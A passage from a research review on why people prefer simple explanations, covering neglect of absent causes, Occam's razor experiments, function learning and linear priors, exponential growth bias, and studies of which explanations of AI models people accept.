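| Share of clocks with each fault | Simple : complex, ignoring absent faults | Simple : complex, counting absent faults |
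|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% : 4%, or 5:1 | 12.8% : 3.2%, or 4:1 |
| 80% | 80% : 64%, or 5:4 | 3.2% : 12.8%, or 1:4 |

When faults are rare, counting the absent ones makes little difference. When they are common, it matters more, because a clock without worn gears is unusual. If each fault has a probability of 80%, the complex explanation is four times as likely as the simple one, because it needs only one fault to be absent and the simple one needs two. In general, if each fault has probability p, the odds in favour of the simple explanation are 1/p when we ignore absences and (1 − p)/p when we count them. Since 1/p is never below 1, someone who ignores absent causes will always lean towards the simple explanation, even when p exceeds 50% and the complex one is more likely.

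Vrantsidis and Lombrozo ran three studies, with 982 people in all, in which both explanations stated explicitly which causes were absent. People answered on a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers here mean they thought the simple explanation more likely. If everyone counted absent causes, the average for common causes would be as far below zero as the average for rare causes was above it. In the first study, with 291 people, the averages for a clock with both problems (or a similar case) were 1.84 when causes were rare and 1.13 when they were common. So people still favoured the simple explanation when causes were common, although it was then only a quarter as likely as the other. Among the 96 participants who judged such cases and saw both rare and common causes, 43% favoured the simple explanation throughout, and 14% correctly switched to the other explanation when causes were common.

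The choice between these two explanations is slightly artificial because neither allows for a clock with all three faults, and about half of all clocks have all three when each fault affects 80% of clocks. In a supplementary study, people therefore judged all eight combinations of faults, and they still rated the simple explanation above the complex one.

The second study, with 389 people, tested whether people pay more attention to absences that make a difference. One scenario involved three factory machines that sometimes need oil. In one version, Machine A takes both mineral and synthetic oil, Machine B takes mineral oil and Machine C takes synthetic oil. On a day when the factory used both kinds, refilling A is enough to explain it, whether or not anyone also refilled B and C. In the other version, A takes four ounces, B and C take two ounces each, and the factory used exactly four ounces,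 so if someone refilled A, nobody refilled B or C. When refills were common, this change lowered the average preference for the simple explanation from 1.67 to 0.72. When participants wrote their own explanations, the share who mentioned a machine that had not needed oil rose from 4% to 23%.

The most effective change was to give each absence a name and an effect of its own. In the third study, 302 people read about machines or medicines. One group learned that each machine was either on or off. Another learned that each was in high-power or low-power mode, so a machine not at high power still used some electricity. When machines were usually on, the first group correctly favoured the complex explanation, but too weakly, with an average of −0.90. The second group averaged −1.89, almost as far from zero as the 2.19 that people gave when high power was rare, so the systematic bias had disappeared.

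This is good evidence that neglect of absent causes contributes to the preference, though the last comparison changed two things at once. When low-power mode counts as a cause, both explanations name three causes, so people who simply liked shorter explanations would no longer have a reason to favour one. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo acknowledge this. The second study helps because its explanations kept their original lengths and the preference still shrank.

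Leaving absent causes out of an explanation is useful. If Alice fetches a glass of water, we can say that she was thirsty without adding that she wasn't watering a plant, putting out a fire or studying refraction. Nobody could list every absent cause, and when causes are rare, leaving out the absent ones seldom changes the answer. One participant in the second study rejected the complex explanation because it required "two separate events as opposed to one single event". That rule is reasonable when events are rare, but in this study it was rare for them to be absent.

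### Counting simplicity twice

People may also favour simple explanations both when judging how likely a cause is and when judging how likely it is to produce the evidence. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) asked 233 people to estimate all the quantities in Bayes' theorem for a version of the alien-disease task. On average, participants put the chance that a random alien had the single disease at 33%, against 23% for the pair. They also thought the single disease more likely to produce the symptoms (81% against 66%). The scenario gave no figures, so neither estimate is clearly wrong.

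But the final judgements favoured the simple explanation by more than these estimates could justify. People rated it about 36 points higher on a 100-point scale, and 27 of those points remained after the researchers controlled for the estimates. Half the participants rated how probable the explanations were and half rated how satisfying they were, and the remaining preference was about the same in both groups. In a second study the researchers supplied the figures, so participants had less to work out. Simplicity then had a smaller effect on judgements of probability, but its effect on satisfaction hardly changed. People apparently use simplicity to fill gaps in what they know about probability, and also like simple explanations for some other reason.

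The clock study contains a similar discrepancy. People favoured misplaced spring-plugs more strongly when they judged a clock with both problems than when they judged a clock picked at random, although the odds were the same in both cases.

A competing account is that people prefer explanations that are easy to follow. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* uses this account to interpret why the bias disappeared when the complex explanation became easier to follow. If that is right, having few causes matters mainly because it usually makes an explanation easier to read, and a well-organised explanation with many causes could do as well as a short one. This account is compatible with the neglect of absent causes, since an explanation that spells out absences is also harder to read.

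### A bias that persists when it hurts

Research on vision allows a more exact comparison of people's preferences with the ideal. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, showed 202 people ten red dots and two black shapes. A computer had picked a random point on one of the shapes and scattered the dots around it. The instructions compared the dots to seeds from a flower growing in one of two flower beds, and participants had to say which bed the flower was in.

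A simpler shape is sometimes the better explanation, as in a choice between a single point and a short line. Suppose one dot lands exactly halfway between the point and the middle of the line. The nearest part of the line explains the dot as well as the point does, but the flower could have been anywhere along the line, and the rest of the line is further from the dot. The dot's average probability over the whole line is therefore lower than its probability under the point, which makes the point the better answer. The difference is about 4% in an example from Piasini and colleagues, where the line is as long as the typical scatter of the dots.

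Piasini and colleagues distinguished four features of a shape that affect this average, and gave about 50 people each a pair of shapes designed to test one of them. They then estimated people's sensitivity to each feature, meaning how heavily they penalised it relative to how heavily they weighed distance. A sensitivity of 0 means people ignored the feature, and 1 is the ideal.

| Kind of complexity | What lowers a shape's average | Finding the flower's bed | Finding the nearest shape |
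|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | Positions vary along a line instead of being fixed at a point | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary | The best-fitting position is at the end of a line, with few others near it | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume | The line is long, with many possible positions | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Robustness | The line curves so that positions near the best one fit worse | 2.21 | 2.27 |

People were sensitive to all four, but only their sensitivity to boundaries was close to ideal. They penalised an extra dimension nearly five times as heavily as they should have, and largely neglected the length of a line. This is a little surprising after the frog experiment, in which people clearly cared whether zorgits could have four different numbers of spots or a hundred. The difference may arise because Blanchard and colleagues stated those numbers, while Piasini's participants had to judge lengths by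 eye.

Participants' sensitivities varied widely, and those whose sensitivities were further from 1 tended to be less accurate. The correlation was strong for dimensionality (−0.69) and robustness (−0.54), and weak for the other two. Some preference for simplicity therefore helped people in this task, but too much made them less accurate. They had little chance to learn the right amount during the experiment, because ideal penalties improved accuracy by only about 1%, or five trials in the whole session, and feedback came only after each block of 100 trials.

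The last column of the table comes from a second task, in which another 201 people saw the same displays but had to say which shape was closest to the centre of the dots. This question has a definite answer that doesn't depend on the complexity of the shapes. People penalised complexity anyway, by similar amounts as in the first task for every feature except dimensionality, where the penalty fell by half but was still well above zero.

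Piasini and colleagues also trained artificial neural networks on each task, 50 at a time. Networks trained to find the flower's bed developed penalties close to the ideal, while those trained to find the nearest shape developed almost none. The researchers infer that people have a general tendency to average over possibilities, while networks do so only when training rewards it. They suggest that people in the nearest-shape task were unsure which point on each shape was nearest, and so considered several. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the networks learned from correct answers to the exact task they were tested on, while people mostly had instructions and a brief practice session. People with as much practice might have lost the bias too.

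eLife published three reviews with *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*. The reviewers praised the preregistered design and the analysis. But one doubted that sensitivity to these quantities shows that people prefer simpler shapes, and found it hard to see how boundaries and robustness relate to simplicity. The researchers replied that people chose the simpler shape more often when the dots were equally far from both. This answers the doubt about preference fairly well, at least for these displays. The same reviewer noted that the study used only four pairs of shapes. The researchers said that it covered more than four cases, because the boundary and robustness penalties also vary with where the dots fall, but they agreed that other shapes were worth testing.

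Another reviewer doubted that people could calculate such penalties on the fly, and wondered whether they use simple rules that approximate them. Piasini and colleagues had suggested something similar in the paper, that people give the most weight to the features that are easiest to compute, and that volume is the hardest. But in their reply they noted that volume in this task depends only on the length of the line. If that makes volume easy to compute, difficulty doesn't explain why people neglected it.

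### Simplicity as efficiency

These accounts all treat the preference as part of working out what is true. Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison, psychologists at the University of Waterloo, propose instead that people like to reach goals with little effort or waste, and judge explanations in the same way. Their first experiment, which Rost describes in *BRAIN LESSONS*, a blog post for trial lawyers, concerned grey flies that turn purple if they eat either calion or a combination of alion and balion. Some participants chose the more appealing explanation of why a fly was purple, and others chose the more appealing way to make one purple. When given no statistics, both groups tended to choose the single cause.

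The Bayesian arguments above don't explain why people choose one mineral over two to make a fly purple, because that choice doesn't require inferring a hidden cause. Feeding the fly one mineral is less trouble than feeding it two. Sehl and her colleagues think the same preference for economy makes the one-mineral explanation appealing. In an interview for the University of Waterloo's *Simplicity is key to understanding and achieving goals*, Sehl said that using fewer causes "seems both faster and more effective", whether people are explaining an outcome or trying to produce one.

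Later experiments added information about how reliably each cause worked. In one, a rock becomes purple 90% of the time after exposure to one substance and rough 90% of the time after exposure to another. A third substance makes it both purple and rough, but only 65% of the time. If the first two work independently, together they produce both changes about 81% of the time. According to Rost, people were more likely to choose two causes when the pair was more reliable than the single cause, both to explain the result and to produce it. Efficiency in this sense therefore includes how reliably a method gets the result.

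That makes the efficiency account hard to separate from the others. People might give similar answers to the two questions because one mechanism produces both, as Sehl and her colleagues believe, or because reliability is a good reason both to choose a method and to believe an explanation. The results without statistics are stronger evidence for the efficiency account, but even there, a person could choose one mineral as a method because it is less work and as an explanation because it seems more probable.

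*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations*, a preprint with two studies and 766 participants, tested whether simplicity is a mental shortcut. If it were, people should rely on it more when trying to be quick, but they relied on it more when trying to be accurate. They generally combined it with information about probability instead of replacing that information with it, and their judgements were slower but more accurate. This counts against the idea that people choose simple explanations out of laziness. It does not directly contradict the account Sehl and her colleagues give in *Doing things efficiently*, which concerns how efficiently the causes produce the outcome, not how hard the person has to think.

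### When the preference is justified

The formula for the clock implies that one cause is a better explanation than two if each has less than a 50% chance of being present, assuming the causes are unrelated, equally common and certain to produce their effects. Many diseases and mechanical faults are far rarer than that, so a person who always guessed one cause would usually be right. Guessing one cause works badly when the causes are common. In a poor region, bad schools and unaffordable housing may each affect most families, so an explanation of one family's poverty that includes only one of them is probably wrong. The guess is even less reliable if the causes tend to occur together, because the combination is then more common than their separate rates suggest.

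The argument from flexibility, by contrast, applies when a hypothesis could have fitted many results and there isn't much data. It may also apply when much of a mechanism is hidden. *Paradoxical parsimony* (2024) reports simulations in which a simplicity bias emerges from Bayesian reasoning about partly hidden mechanisms, and argues that hidden complexity can favour a simpler theory. As observations accumulate, the penalty for flexibility matters less relative to fit, as in the example of the 200 tosses.

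Even when a preference for simplicity is justified, people make an error if they count simplicity twice. Someone who already knows that one disease is half as common as a pair of diseases, and that both explanations fully account for the symptoms, has no reason to judge the single disease more likely because it is simpler. Finding it more satisfying is irrational only if they also conclude that it is more likely to be true. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that explanations with fewer unexplained causes are efficient to represent and communicate. That is an advantage, but it has no bearing on which diseases a patient has.

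None of these arguments easily applies to a shortened list of factors from a lender's model, because shortening the list doesn't involve choosing between rival guesses about a hidden cause. Leaving factors out doesn't make the list false, although readers may assume the missing factors are irrelevant. Data usually isn't scarce either. With a method such as LIME, a researcher can run as many altered copies of a case through the model as time allows, so the risk of fitting noise is a weak reason to limit an explanation to six words. A better reason is that people may find six words easier to use than sixty.

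## Do people expect relationships to be linear and few?

Psychologists have mostly tested whether people expect linear relationships by studying function learning, in which a person sees paired values of two quantities and works out how one depends on the other. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a driver learning how hard to press the accelerator in a rental car.

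### Learning from examples

In a typical experiment, a bar appears on a screen, and the participant predicts the length of a second bar and then sees the correct length. After many rounds, the experimenter shows new bars without giving the answers. Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues reviewed several decades of these experiments in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*. People learn rising straight lines fastest, then rising curves, relationships that fall, relationships that change direction, and cycles such as a sine wave. Their first answers tend to follow a rising straight line even when the true relationship is S-shaped, and move towards the curve with practice.

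These expectations depend on what the quantities are and how researchers measure them. People told that the bars stand for price and quality expect them to rise together, and learn more slowly if quality falls as price rises in the examples. When Koh and Meyer taught people to match tones of different durations with movements of different sizes, linear relationships were easier to learn only if the researchers measured both quantities on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiples. A relationship that is linear on that scale is usually curved on an ordinary one.

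Expecting relationships to be linear and few is an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Any learner with few examples needs some bias of this kind. Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, fitted a straight line, a quadratic curve (one with a single bend) and a much more flexible curve to ten noisy points from a gentle curve. The flexible curve came closest to the points, but it also fitted the noise, so its predictions varied greatly from one sample to the next. With a hundred points, its flexibility did little harm. The straight line was too rigid in this example, and a bias towards straight lines helps only if many relationships are nearly straight. Griffiths adds that an inductive bias need not be innate, since it can come from experience with other problems or from the limits of working memory.

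### Chains of learners

In a 2007 experiment, Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky passed relationships down chains of people to find out which ones survived. They arranged 288 psychology students in 32 chains of nine. The first student in each chain saw 50 horizontal bars one at a time, set the height of a vertical bar to go with each, and then saw the correct height. The student then took a test of 50 bars, half of them new, without feedback. These answers became the "correct" heights for the next student, who did not know where they came from.

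Eight chains began with a rising straight line, eight with a falling one, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs. After nine students, 28 of the 32 chains had reached a rising straight line, most within a few students. Three had reached a falling line and one had not settled. Students produced a falling line at some point in eleven chains, including all eight that began with one, so people seem to find falling lines plausible too, though less so than rising ones.

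The reason for using chains is a mathematical result about learners who follow Bayes' theorem. Each learner starts with the same prior, combines it with the examples, adopts a hypothesis with the probability it then deserves, and produces new examples from it. The chance that the next learner adopts hypothesis i when the last one held j is:

P(i | j) = sum over possible examples d of P(i | d) × P(d | j)

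If learners at one point in the chain hold each hypothesis with its prior probability, the examples they produce have the frequencies the prior predicts. The next learners update on those examples and, on average, end up with the prior again. Under fairly general conditions, a chain that starts anywhere else moves towards this state, and the first learner's examples eventually have no effect.

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose people expect nine relationships in ten to rise and one in ten to fall, and that 80% of the time a learner's answers give the right impression of what the learner believes. After seeing examples that seem to fall, the first learner gives a falling line a probability of (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 31%. The second learner believes in a falling line 13% of the time and the third 11%. The probability then settles at 10%, the share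 that people expected before seeing any examples.

This result requires learners to adopt hypotheses in proportion to their probability. If learners in the invented case always chose the likelier hypothesis, every chain would switch to a rising line immediately, and a researcher might conclude that nobody expects falling lines. The proof also assumes that all learners share the same prior, which is probably not exactly true of 288 students. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people favour rising lines most, but it doesn't show that people give rising lines a probability of 28 in 32. Kalish and his colleagues say that mapping the prior precisely would take much more data.

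The bars may also have contributed to the result. The rising line in this experiment paired short horizontal bars with short vertical bars of nearly the same length. A student who had forgotten the examples and matched the two lengths would have produced this line without any belief about how quantities are related.

### Predicting beyond the examples

Expectations have more influence where people have no examples. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, asked 108 students to learn how the amount of an unknown substance affects arousal. The students practised 200 times with amounts from 30 to 70, and then made predictions for the whole range from 0 to 100. A third of them learned a straight line, a third a rising curve that flattens out, and a third a hill-shaped quadratic curve:

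arousal = 210 − (amount − 50)² / 12

By the end of practice, the three groups' average error was 2.4 on a scale of 250, and it was only slightly larger for new amounts between 30 and 70. Outside that range, most of the students who had learned the hill predicted correctly that arousal would fall on both sides, but not by enough. The formula gives about 2 at either end of the full range of amounts, while a straight line continuing the hill's slope from the edge of the practised range would reach about 77. These 29 students averaged 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end, much closer to the straight line than to the curve.

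Of the other seven students in that group, five extended the hill on one side only, and two extended it on neither side, repeating heights they had already learned. The 2024 paper *Function estimation* describes such differences as fairly stable. People who extend a smooth pattern also tend to use rules when they sort objects into categories, while those who repeat nearby answers tend to rely on remembered examples.

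The students who had learned the straight line did not extend it perfectly either. Their predictions were too low at both ends, which is odd if they had understood that the relationship was linear. DeLosh and colleagues explain the results with a model in which people remember individual examples and, for a new amount, extend a straight line from the nearest ones. On this account, people can make straight-line predictions without believing that the whole relationship is straight.

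Lucas and colleagues attribute the same behaviour to a prior over kinds of relationship. They gave rising lines a probability of about 88%, falling lines 11%, quadratic curves 1% and other smooth curves 0.1%. They chose these values to reflect which relationships people find easy to learn, but did not adjust them to fit the results. With this prior alone, the model's predictions for the hill had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's predictions. The correlation rose to 0.96 when the model allowed different parts of the data to follow different relationships.

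The researchers also simulated the chains of learners with their model. It too moved towards rising lines, but more slowly than the students had. The researchers suggest that some people may expect rising lines even more strongly than the model did, or may dismiss points that don't fit as anomalies. *Recognition of Exceptions and Rule-Consistent Items in the Function Learning Domain* reports an experiment consistent with the second suggestion. Participants learned twelve pairs, some of which broke a falling linear rule. They learned and recognised the exceptions less well than the pairs that followed the rule, and often falsely recognised new pairs that followed it.

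### Exponential growth

The best-known practical example of straight-line thinking is exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who define the bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively." If 100 people have a disease and the number grows by 30% a day, about 1,380 have it after ten days. Someone who adds 30 people a day would expect only 400. Researchers have documented the bias since the 1970s, including among people with an advanced education in mathematics.

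*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. The average estimates formed almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%. This pattern is better evidence that people expect linear growth than a low estimate alone, because a person could expect growth to accelerate and still underestimate how fast. The averages curved slightly upward because some participants allowed for acceleration.

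Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% to 91% of participants, depending on how the researchers presented the growth, expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, but the participants underestimated it too. Their estimates were better when the researchers told them how long cases took to double instead of the daily growth rate.

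Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues found in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) that people estimated exponential growth much more accurately when the chart had a logarithmic scale. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on such a chart. People may extend straight lines on both kinds of chart, which would make them roughly right on a logarithmic one and badly wrong on an ordinary one.

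### Patterns that are not straight

With enough evidence, people learn many other patterns. *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* (2014) compared several accounts of how people predict new values after learning straight and curved relationships. Polynomials at least as complex as the true relationship described the answers best, which suggests that people don't always fall back on a line. But Eunhee Byun's dissertation, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, found that people often returned to their prior expectations when they predicted beyond the examples, even after learning the relationship very well.

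*Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (2025) tested how people extend a V-shaped relationship. Participants practised with inputs from 80 to 120, where the output fell until 100 and then rose. Beyond that range, some continued the two arms of the V, while others predicted further turns, as if the V were part of a repeating zigzag. Both groups used straight segments, but the second group expected the slope to keep changing direction, which no single weight could represent.

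People also recognise patterns made from simpler ones, such as a seasonal cycle on top of a rising trend. Schulz (2019), in *Précis for “Towards a unifying theory of generalization”*, builds on Lucas and colleagues' model. In experiments published in 2017, Schulz and colleagues asked people to choose between two continuations of a curve, and participants consistently preferred continuations composed of simple parts to ones that lacked this structure. Li and colleagues (2023) similarly describe priors that favour repetition, symmetry and smoothness as well as straight lines. The preference for lines in simple experiments may therefore be one case of a wider preference for regular patterns.

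### Combining several cues

In all these experiments, people were given one input, but an explanation of a loan decision usually lists several. Even if each input has a straight-line effect, the effects may not simply add up. Peter Juslin, Linnea Karlsson and Henrik Olsson proposed in 2008 that when the effects do add up, people can work out the effect of each input and add them one at a time. They proposed that people rely more on their memory of similar cases when inputs combine in another way, such as by multiplying. In three experiments, participants shifted between these strategies according to how the inputs combined.

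If this is right, a list of weights matches the kind of calculation that people can do deliberately. An experienced loan officer might know that missed payments matter more for poor applicants but struggle to state this as a rule, because the knowledge consists of remembered applicants. The officer would then add factors together because of a limit on deliberate reasoning, and need not believe that their effects are additive.

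People can also deal with an interaction by dividing a problem into separate cases. Lucas and colleagues describe a study of firefighters who learned one relationship between wind, slope and fire speed for ordinary forest fires and another for back burns, which crews light deliberately to limit later fires. Kalish and colleagues found in 2004 that people may do this even without labels, treating data that a single curve could explain as several overlapping straight lines. A single list of weights can't describe all of these simple relationships together.

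### Few causes and few dimensions

Evidence that people expect few factors to matter comes mainly from research on causal and category learning. Lu (2008) and colleagues proposed that people expect causes to be "sparse and strong", meaning few in number and each highly effective. In their model, causes act independently. If a medicine causes a headache with probability c, and everything else causes one with probability b, then:

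P(headache) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − c)

With b at 50% and c at 60%, the chance of a headache is 80%. A linear rule would add the two probabilities and give 110%, so this rule isn't linear. The prior favours cases where either the medicine or the background causes nearly all the headaches.

Lu and colleagues compared this model with others across many sets of judgements. It accounted for people's judgements of how strong a cause was and of whether there was a causal link at all. But a good fit is only indirect evidence for a prior, because a different prior might fit as well or better. Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, measured people's expectations directly. They used a version of the chain method in which each participant's answers determined the data they saw next. Their earlier conference paper, *Estimating human priors on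 causal strength*, reports that the resulting prior was "quite different" from those other researchers had proposed. In the full study, a model with the measured prior also compared favourably with other models in predicting a separate set of judgements.

The evidence for a sparse prior in causal learning is therefore weaker than the evidence for a linear prior in function learning, where the chains agreed with earlier findings. Both causal studies also concerned the strength of one candidate cause against an unspecified background, so they did not directly measure how many of thirty possible factors people expect to matter.

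Category learning provides clearer evidence that people favour few dimensions. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had people learn to sort eight objects that differed in shape, size and colour into two groups of four. The easiest groupings to learn depended on one feature, such as black objects in one group and white in the other. Griffiths reports that when researchers passed groupings of four and four down chains of learners, the ones that were easiest to learn soon became the most common.

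The harder groupings help to separate sparsity from linearity. One puts black triangles and white squares together, whatever their size. It uses only two features, but the effect of colour depends on shape, so no sum of separate weights can reproduce it. Another gives an object one point each for being black, triangular and large, and puts objects with two or more points together. That rule is additive but uses all three features. In the 1961 experiments, people learned the two-feature grouping more easily, so using fewer features seems to have helped them more than being able to add the features up. However, Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues found in 2013 that this advantage depended partly on whether the instructions encouraged people to look for a rule.

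### From predicting to choosing an explanation

The function-learning and causal-learning studies mostly show what people infer from data, not which explanations they would accept. *Simplicity and Goodness-of-Fit in Explanation* (Johnson, Jin and Keil, 2014) came closer to testing acceptance, with three experiments on how people without special training judge curves fitted to points on a graph. Statisticians have criteria for when a better fit justifies a more complex curve, so the researchers could compare people's preferences with those criteria.

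People tended to choose more complex curves than the criteria recommended. If they had a general preference for straight lines, they should have chosen curves that were too simple. The result agrees with Johnson, Valenti and Keil's later argument that people take complexity as a sign of a good fit.

These choices can be consistent with the results from function learning. In those experiments, people saw the examples one at a time and had to produce the pattern from memory, and a line is easy to remember and extend. In the curve-fitting experiments, people saw all the points at once and chose among curves that were already drawn. It is easy to see that a winding curve passes close to the points, but much harder to see that it might be fitting noise. The same person could predict in straight lines when producing a pattern from memory and choose a more complicated curve when offered one.

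A rejected loan applicant who receives a list of weights has no set of past decisions to learn from and no data points to check the fit against. The applicant may therefore resist a straight-line explanation less than people did when they saw the graphs, but the curve-fitting experiments did not test this.

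## Which explanations of AI systems do people accept?

When people compare explanations of AI systems, they usually like the longer one better or have no clear preference. This agrees with the curve-fitting experiments, in which people chose more complicated curves than statistical criteria justify, but not with the alien-disease experiments, in which most people chose a single cause. People may also follow a system's advice less once they learn it comes from a simple formula.

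### Short and long rules

Some models consist of if-then rules, such as "if a mushroom smells foul, it is poisonous". Software that learns such rules usually favours short ones, because long rules are more likely to fit noise in the data. Its designers often assume people find short rules more acceptable too. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) tested this assumption in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, using 158 pairs of rules about poisonous mushrooms, the quality of life in cities, traffic deaths by country and film ratings. Each pair contained a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of examples. Online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The researchers define plausibility as how likely a user is to accept a model.

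The project collected 2,958 judgements in five experiments. The first experiment, with 1,002 judgements, tested how the length of a rule affects preference. The researchers used a rank correlation, which is positive if people tended to prefer the longer rule. The correlation was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities, but did not differ reliably from zero for traffic (0.05) or films (−0.01). People therefore did not prefer short rules in any domain.

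Some of the preference for long rules came from a misunderstanding of "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests need not be both. A reader who takes a rule's conditions this way will think each extra condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it actually covers fewer. In a second experiment, the researchers admitted only people who showed they understood "and" in the logical sense. The preference for long rules about cities disappeared (−0.03), while the one for mushrooms shrank to 0.28. The stricter test also removed many more people (44% failed it for mushrooms, up from 13%), so the second group may have been more careful in other ways.

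Long rules for identifying poisonous mushrooms may be convincing because they describe the mushroom more fully. One short rule uses only a foul smell, while a long rule that covers about as many poisonous mushrooms lists a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of an elephant, which we can identify by its trunk alone but picture better if we also hear about its size, grey skin, tusks and ears. However, the mushroom result depends on just ten pairs of rules. The analysis also treated every judgement as independent even though the same people judged several pairs, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

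In a third experiment, people saw how accurate the film rules were. They tended to prefer rules with a higher percentage of correct predictions (a correlation of 0.24), but their preferences did not reliably depend on how many films the percentage was based on (−0.08). In one pair, the short rule predicted bad ratings for English-language films and was right for 518 of 995 (52%). The longer rule applied only to English-language films from 2010 and was right for 29 of 55 (53%). With so few films, that difference means almost nothing. Longer rules often fit a small group of cases slightly better, so people who look only at the percentage may choose a longer rule without good reason.

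Earlier studies reached different conclusions about length, partly because they measured different things. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Huysmans and others in which people answered questions about small models more quickly and accurately than about large ones. This shows that small models are easier to use, but not that people find them more convincing. In another 2011 study, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models directly. The students found larger models more understandable when the subject was labour, which the researchers expected them to know about, and smaller ones when it was contact lenses. This may be because people who know a subject notice what a short explanation leaves out.

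In an early example, medical experts accepted additive explanations but did not want sparse ones. Kononenko reported in 1993 that they rejected one program's rules because the rules were too short. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, a model that adds up the evidence from each fact about a patient separately. These explanations gave a weight for every fact, grouped into facts for and against the diagnosis.

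There is less evidence on whether people prefer explanations in which each factor always points in the same direction. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Pazzani and others found in 2001 that experts were more willing to accept rules that met this condition. A rule that treats more missed payments as a good sign would violate it. The finding fits the tendency to expect rising or falling relationships, but it does not show that experts wanted straight lines, because a curve can also rise steadily.

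### Three factors or six

The conditions of a rule must all hold together, while each factor in a weighted list counts separately. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, tested how many factors people want to see. Their respondents read about a fictional person who had seen an online advertisement or applied for a loan, and chose which of two explanations they would prefer in that person's place. Some explanations named three factors and others six.

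In the first study, 216 respondents preferred six factors, both for advertisements and for refused loans. The researchers gave each property of an explanation a score for how much it added to the explanation's appeal. Six factors scored 0.65 more than three for advertisements and 0.92 more for loans. In the standard model for such choices, the probability of choosing the longer of two otherwise similar explanations is:

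P(longer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference in score))

This gives about 66% for advertisements and 72% for loans, so the preference was clear but far from universal. In a second study, with 960 respondents, explanations with six factors again did better for approved loans and refused mortgages, but the difference was not significant when the bank had refused a small loan to buy a laptop. Respondents who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning were no more likely to choose six factors.

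These percentages depend on an assumption, because nobody in either study chose between two explanations that differed only in length. Every question paired a ranking of the factors behind the decision with a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. One explanation had three factors and the other had six. To separate the effects of length and format, the researchers assumed that length has the same effect in both formats. That could be wrong, because people might find six reasons for a refusal thorough but six things to fix before the next application discouraging.

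The comparison of formats comes closer to testing whether people like lists of weighted factors. For advertisements, respondents preferred rankings of the factors in favour of showing the advertisement. For loans, they preferred rankings to counterfactual explanations when the loan was approved, but had no reliable preference when it was refused. A counterfactual explanation is clearly useful to applicants who are refused, because it shows what they could change.

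Six factors is still a short list. Ribeiro and colleagues also used six when people compared classifiers with LIME, and Ramon and colleagues expect longer lists to become less popular at some point. Their result is evidence against cutting the list from six factors to three, but it can't show whether people would want twenty.

### Which details people miss

The agent study by Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, looked at what happens when software removes particular kinds of detail. A reasoning system called Consensus drew conclusions such as "this vessel is fishing illegally" or "there will be heavy fog", and kept a record of every step. Another program turned the record into an explanation and could shorten it in three ways:

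1. It could remove restatements and trivial logical steps.
2. It could remove the general rules that connect the facts to the conclusion, such as why certain weather conditions produce fog.
3. It could remove background knowledge, such as the wind speeds to expect from a category 2 cyclone.

The researchers measured an explanation's length by the number of causes in it, as Pacer and Lombrozo had done. They analysed the answers of 111 online participants, who saw a shorter and a longer explanation side by side and rated their agreement with five statements about each. Participants generally rated the longer explanation higher. But they rated the longest version, which included restatements and trivial steps, no higher than one without them, and many called it repetitive.

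Participants missed the connecting rules most when these were left out, and one wrote that an explanation without them was "disjointed". Opinions on background knowledge depended on the case. One participant valued the information on humidity in a prediction of thunderstorm asthma because it helped explain the attacks. In a heatwave prediction, participants thought the background knowledge that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25 was too obvious to include. Five people with a defence background gave similar answers in a separate study, but that is too few to show how experts in general would respond.

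Two of the five statements, on whether an explanation was complete and whether it had enough detail, may have favoured long explanations. Participants also had to say on each page whether the second explanation, always the longer one, contained helpful information that the first lacked. This may have led them to look for gaps in the shorter explanation. But they did not favour longer explanations when the extra text was redundant, so they were not simply counting causes.

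*Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, a small 2025 workshop study by Sinha, Mickus and colleagues, distinguishes concise explanations from appropriate ones. It used 24 language models that classified short texts as positive or negative. Each explanation gave every word a weight. Three annotators compared pairs of explanations and said which gave weight to fewer words, which emphasised the words they would have paid attention to, and which made more sense.

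Annotators were only slightly more likely to pick the explanation they found more concise as the appropriate one (a correlation of 0.29) or the sensible one (0.27). Their judgements of appropriateness and sensibleness were much more closely related (0.67). This shows a weak preference for simplicity at best, though the researchers call it moderate, because the annotators rated conciseness as a description of the explanations rather than saying whether they liked them.

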